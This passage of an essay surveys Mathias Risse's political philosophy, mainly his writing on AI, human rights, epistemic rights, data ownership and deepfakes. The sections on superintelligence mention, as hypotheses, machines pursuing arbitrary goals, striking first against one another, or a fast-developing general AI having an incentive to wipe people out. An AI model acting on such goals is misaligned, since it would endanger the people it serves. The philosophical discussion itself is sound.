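According to the students, Risse told them in 2018–19 that he and Zeckhauser had meant to take a neutral, statistical approach, and that he still thought profiling was justified in some situations. He also told them that he had declined invitations from far-right groups to speak about the paper. He has since addressed the subject in a "Statement Regarding My 2004 Paper on Racial Profiling", which Harvard Kennedy School lists on his faculty page among his pre-pandemic writings on race and protest.

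### Commentary on American politics

Since early 2025 Risse has often written about current events on the center's website, under a notice that the views are his own. In one piece he declared his solidarity with international students and visitors. He wrote that the center sees itself as a distinctly international place because human rights are for everyone. He added that Harvard, as the country's oldest university, is also one of the most American places.

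He also writes for the student newspaper. When an article there asked why the center was not covering Ukraine, Myanmar or Congo, Risse and Gates replied in a letter that they had held events on Ukraine and Congo that semester and interviewed a Burmese activist for their podcast.

He explained his view of American politics more fully in The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2025), an interview in which Harvard's rules on speech kept him from speaking as director. He said that the United States was now the most important place in the world for human rights, because Americans were questioning their commitment to democracy and human rights as never before. That comparison is hard to accept for a country that once had slavery and segregation. His main point, about what happens next, was less gloomy. He called the present a "dialectical moment", in which a Christian nationalist movement is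 pushing toward authoritarian government while states, cities, some universities and street protesters resist. He thinks neither side is bound to win, so it matters whether people take part, and he was troubled by how many at Harvard seemed to be keeping their heads down and thinking about their careers.

In the same interview he discussed Gaza, which he had written about a year into the war. He thinks people should acknowledge the suffering and the claims of both sides without using a "but" to dismiss either. Risse, who has German and American citizenship, believes the Holocaust obliges Germany to support Israel's security. He infers that Germany also has an obligation to the Palestinians, including to help them get a state, because they live on the same territory. This inference is rather hasty, since living nearby does not by itself give anyone a claim on Germany. It is more convincing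 if one adds that a country that helps secure a state shares some responsibility for the other people under that state's power.

Risse said it was not a very fun time to direct a human rights center, but that the job obliged him to defend human rights standards and explain the thinking behind them. The Carr-Ryan Center still lists him as faculty director, alongside its fellows for 2026–27.

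## The turn to artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

Risse began publishing on artificial intelligence in the year he became director of the center. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he starts from the rarely stated assumption behind human rights that human life deserves a protection other forms of life do not. Intelligent machines might one day put this assumption in doubt. He wanted the human rights movement to join the discussion early, because engineers would go on building such machines whether or not the movement took part.

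Risse sorted the problems by how soon they were likely to arise, and some already had. An algorithm that helps decide who gets parole or insurance learns from past decisions, so if those were racist or sexist, its recommendations probably will be too. Another system had predicted verdicts of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. He expected courts to be tempted to let such systems decide cases once they improved, and people might then lose their cases for reasons nobody could explain to them.

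In the medium term, Risse worries about work. Landowners needed tenants, and factory owners needed workers and customers, but people who grow rich from data and clever machines may not need anybody else. He grants that new technology has so far created more jobs than it destroyed, but he thinks it would be naive to count on this continuing, since people would need a far better education to compete for the new jobs. Millions could lose their place in society as well as their income.

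In the long term, people may have to live with machines that surpass them intellectually and perhaps morally. Risse called this "highly speculative" in the abstract of the 2019 journal version of *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*. In *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), he could point to programs that had taught themselves the rules of games and to language models with human-like output. AI has advanced a great deal further since, and machines that outthink people are now a much less remote prospect, though it is still just as unclear whether they would also be morally better.

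### Would a superintelligence share human values?

A superintelligence is a machine far more intelligent than any person. Risse treats the question of what it would value as a new version of an old dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that reason does not determine anyone's goals. If he was right, a superintelligence could have any goal, such as the stock example of filling the universe with paperclips. Risse also asks how people would know that such a machine was wrong if it were so much cleverer than they are.

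Kant thought that morality follows from rationality. In Risse's rough version of the argument, things have value only because rational beings choose them, so anyone who values anything must also value the capacity to choose. Other rational beings have the same capacity, so a being that mistreats them for its own ends contradicts itself. If the argument works, a superintelligence might be a model of good conduct. It might even treat strangers better than people do, because it would lack instincts that evolved in small groups. But Risse acknowledges that many philosophers reject the argument. The doubtful step is from valuing one's own capacity to choose to valuing everybody else's.

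Thomas Hobbes argued that without a common authority, even peaceful people have reason to strike first because they cannot be sure that others will hold back. He concluded that they would therefore accept a ruler. Several superintelligences might reason the same way about one another, but their arrangement would not necessarily benefit people.

Risse also considers the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that morality involves responding appropriately to what is valuable. On this view, a superintelligence might respect humans because the human brain is astounding. But animals have astounding abilities too, and people have seldom treated them with much respect. Risse hopes that a superintelligence would do better, and he sees no need for pessimism, although the arguments he considers mostly end in doubt.

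Whichever philosopher is right, Risse advises designers to try to give AI systems values that match human ones, a task known as value alignment. He would base these values on human rights, because they already have wide support and the United Nations has principles for applying them to business. At a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, AI researchers had agreed on their own principles, which mention human dignity, rights and cultural diversity. Risse complained that such efforts had no connection to the human rights movement. Others in the field consider it ethical imperialism to build in human rights and would rather have machines learn from moral opinions around the world. Risse also expected China to take its own approach, and had little hope that everyone would adopt one solution.

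### Inequality and the moral status of machines

Risse and Livingston looked three decades ahead in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019). They focused on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work rather than one specialized task. They acknowledged that experts disagree about whether superintelligence is feasible, then asked what such machines and people would owe each other.

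Risse had already discussed what people might owe machines in a February 2019 paper, *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*. He borrowed two ideas from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose Nazi involvement he calls a very real concern. Heidegger thought that technology, besides providing tools, changes how people see things. A hydroelectric plant leads people to see the Rhine as a supply of water power, while an old wooden bridge lets them go on seeing it as a river. Eventually people may treat everything, including each other, as a resource. Heidegger also thought that people understand the world by living in it with a body and caring about things. Risse infers that a machine would not become human just by becoming more intelligent.

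He then returned to inequality, using the film *Elysium*, in which the rich live on a space station and everyone else lives on a ruined Earth. In Risse's view, people can demand social justice because they cooperate in an economy and obey its rules. If machines made them superfluous, they would lose the grounds for that demand. They could still appeal to common humanity, but he doubts that this would move the rich. He therefore wants more distributive justice now, at home and globally, while people still depend on one another. He thinks the human rights movement has paid too little attention to distributive justice.

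This is convincing as a warning about political power, since people whom nobody needs have little to bargain with. But it seems too strong as a claim about justice, because it would allow the rich to end their obligations by pushing others out of the economy. It also fits badly with Risse's earlier argument about the state, in which he appealed to coercion as well as cooperation. A government would still coerce its unemployed citizens and would owe them a justification for doing so.

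Risse uses a classification by the philosopher James Moor to explain how a machine might acquire moral status. Any robot that can help or harm people is an "ethical impact agent". A cash machine with a daily limit is an "implicit ethical agent", because its designers built in a safeguard. An "explicit ethical agent" can weigh ethical considerations and work out what to do. A "full ethical agent" also has something like consciousness, intentionality or free will. Risse thinks some explicit ethical agents would deserve serious moral consideration, even if they deserved less than people do.

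Risse reviews the main theories of mind and finds none that rules out a conscious machine. If people have immaterial souls, it is hard to see why a soul could inhabit a carbon body but not a silicon one. If consciousness emerges when matter is organized in the right way, silicon might be organized that way too. Functionalists have the least difficulty with machine minds because they define a mental state by the role it plays, just as anything that does a kidney's job is a kidney. Even Daniel Dennett, who thought human-level AI would cost too much to be worth building, considered it possible in principle. Risse concludes that some machines will quite plausibly have moral status, perhaps enough for human rights. He suggests that there might one day be a Universal Declaration of the Rights of Full Ethical Agents.

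Risse argues well against certainty that machines cannot have minds, but less well that they will have them. Moor's classification does not help much either, because it concerns how a thing acts rather than what others owe it. A newborn has human rights despite being unable to weigh ethical considerations, and a program might weigh them expertly without feeling anything. Consciousness seems to matter more, but Risse admits that nobody knows how to determine whether a machine is conscious.

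### Digital lifeworlds and epistemic rights

By 2023 Risse had expanded these ideas into a political theory. He uses the term "digital lifeworlds" for human life as people increasingly live it through data, networks and intelligent machines. In the book's *Introduction* (2023) he uses the physicist Max Tegmark's three stages of life to place these lifeworlds in history. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, only evolves. Life 2.0, which includes people, can also redesign its culture. Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well, and advanced AI might be the first example.

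Risse starts from Rawls, who in his view neglected both technology and the position of citizens as "knowers and knowns". He turns to Marxists on technology and largely to the French philosopher Michel Foucault on the position of citizens. In an Italian review of *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, Giuseppe de Ruvo sees this mixture as a response to a digital revolution that calls for some philosophical experiment. Linda Eggert (2025), reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks it is more deeply about the ambitions of political philosophy itself.

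Meeting that standard would take more than applying Rawls to a few new problems. Risse comes closest in the chapter *Learning from the Amish* (2023). The Amish carefully control how technology shapes their community's future. Risse thinks technology and its regulation should be nearly as central to mainstream politics as they are to Amish life, though he does not propose living as the Amish do. Philosophers would then have to treat the design of a search engine or a social network as a political question from the start.

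In *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, Risse mainly proposes a new generation of human rights. Scholars often divide human rights into civil and political rights, economic and social rights, and rights of whole peoples, such as the right to development. Risse wants to add epistemic rights, which protect people both as knowers and as people others know things about. He adapts Foucault's idea of an episteme, roughly the rules that determine what counts as knowledge in a society. He gives each person four roles within it, as an individual and a collective subject of knowledge and as an individual and a collective object of it.

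A woman who applies for a loan is an individual subject when she looks up interest rates, and a collective subject when she corrects a false story about her bank that others are sharing. She is an individual object when the bank checks her payment history, and a collective object when her data help the bank predict how people like her will behave.

Risse derives several rights, including rights to education about data, to a say in the design of technical systems and to have some personal information forgotten. European Union law already recognizes the last of these. He also proposes a right to exercise human intelligence, which would matter most in a world of much smarter machines. He thinks the law may protect truth in public life, but he does not propose a general right to truth, because people need stories that give their lives meaning and a liberal state should leave their religions alone.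 On this view, a state could presumably punish someone for spreading a false election date but not for teaching a false account of creation.

In *Hyperconnectivity and Its Discontents*, a joint review named after the other book it covers, Kehlenbach (2024) considers the attention to these problems of knowledge Risse's most important contribution. A skeptic might say existing rights to privacy, education and free expression already cover these problems. Risse's best answer is the role of collective object. A bank can draw conclusions about the woman from what it knows about other people, even if she has kept all her own data private, so a right that protects only her own file would not help her.

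### Who should control data?

Risse argues that data about different people are connected. One person's data reveal things about family and friends, and they are worth little until somebody combines them with data from a great many others. He therefore calls data "social facts", the sociologist Émile Durkheim's term for patterns that people generate together and that no individual controls. He thinks people overlook these connections when they compare data to oil or regard them as a kind of labor for which users should be paid.

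Risse then applies Grotius's argument that nobody can own the sea. If people generate the patterns together, a company does not own them because it collected them, just as a captain does not own the waters he crosses. Risse concludes that data should belong to people collectively. By his earlier reasoning about patents, a company could presumably still claim a fair return on its work.

The Cambridge Analytica affair, which Risse called "a wake-up call" in 2018, supports his case against treating data as private property. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained Facebook data from the maker of a personality quiz app. A few hundred thousand people installed the app, but it also gathered data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. If those who took the quiz had owned their data, they could have sold it, along with information about friends who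 had not consented.

The comparison with the sea fits this case less well. Copying data does not use it up, just as sailing does not use up the sea, but the problem here was that Facebook had given an outsider access. If the data had been as open as the sea, Cambridge Analytica could have collected it without a quiz.

Risse can reply that collective control does not mean open access. Society would manage the data, and epistemic rights would limit what anyone could do with it. This reply is reasonable, but it departs from his model. He had said that ownership involves no exclusion when the owner is humanity as a whole, and the owners of this data would constantly have to exclude people. Somebody would also have to act on society's behalf. If that were the government, it would hold the same voter profiles that Cambridge Analytica wanted. So the argument from Grotius gives a reason to deny that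 Facebook owns the patterns, but protecting people would depend mostly on the epistemic rights.

### Democracy, deepfakes and machine citizens

Risse also imagines a vast AI system greatly improving democracy. It would give voters accurate information, spot corruption at once and flag misleading arguments, and more people would take part in politics. He is wary of this picture because it treats politics as a problem with one best solution. Citizens who left the solution to a machine might never learn to govern together. In addition, no one can fully explain how such systems reach their conclusions, and people who must obey a decision are entitled to reasons for it. Better methods of explaining AI could solve the second problem, but even perfect explanations would not give citizens practice in governing.

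A chapter on deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, grew out of a 2021 article with Catherine Kerner. Risse takes the harm of pornographic deepfakes seriously, but he expects the technology to have creative uses that nobody can yet foresee. He thinks the law should punish people for distributing such videos, not for making them. He argues that making one and showing it to nobody is not very different from fantasizing.

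One reviewer found this confusing and asked when a video counts as a fantasy and when it counts as a material object. Risse's best answer is that a ban on private videos would come close to punishing thoughts, and that the worst humiliation begins when other people see them. But a video, unlike a fantasy, can leak. The reviewer also noted that Risse mentions Pamela Anderson as the most-searched person of the early internet without saying that she was a victim of nonconsensual pornography. Her tape was genuine, but it was private until somebody stole it, which is a good reason not to treat a private video as harmless.

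In the last chapter Risse asks whether machines could become members of a political community. He imagines general AI developing slowly enough for people and machines to get used to each other, after which the machines might ask for a say in the rules. Risse would respond with what Rawls called public reason, in which citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy justify their common laws with reasons the others can accept. People and machines would only have to find terms on which each could respect the other's kind of intelligence, even if they disagreed about what makes a life worthwhile. Risse fears that general AI would have an incentive to wipe people out if it developed very fast.

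Kehlenbach doubts that public reason can survive such an upheaval, because if AI changes even what people understand by life, it may also do away with the ideas of justice that were supposed to control it. He accuses Risse of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. The charge seems unfair. Risse does write that technology "shapes human life", but he also holds up the Amish as an example and wants people to have a right to take part in designing technology.

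The worry about public reason is harder to answer, because public reason depends on participants wanting terms that others can accept. A superintelligence that needed nothing from people would want such terms only if it already had suitable values. Risse's first paper, which discusses Hume and Kant, leaves open whether it would have them. He can reply that if superintelligence arrives slowly, people will have time to instill those values. His hopes for political membership therefore depend on value alignment, a technical problem that political philosophy cannot solve by itself.

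### Indigenous thought and technology

More recently, Risse has also worked on Indigenous philosophies around the world, especially in the United States. He writes on his website that this subject is closer to AI than it might appear. His book examined how AI changes political thinkers' traditional debates. He then asked whose voices are missing from the debates that an age of ecological crisis and rapid innovation needs, which led him to Indigenous thought.

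This is a reason to listen to Indigenous thinkers, but it doesn't explain what they would add. The Heidegger paper suggests one possibility. In it, Risse wanted people to care about things as they are independently of us, instead of seeing resources everywhere, and many Indigenous thinkers describe land, rivers and animals as relatives to whom people have obligations. He could not easily add that idea to his existing theory, because his argument for common ownership of the earth includes only humans as owners and assumes that people's basic needs matter more than any environmental value.
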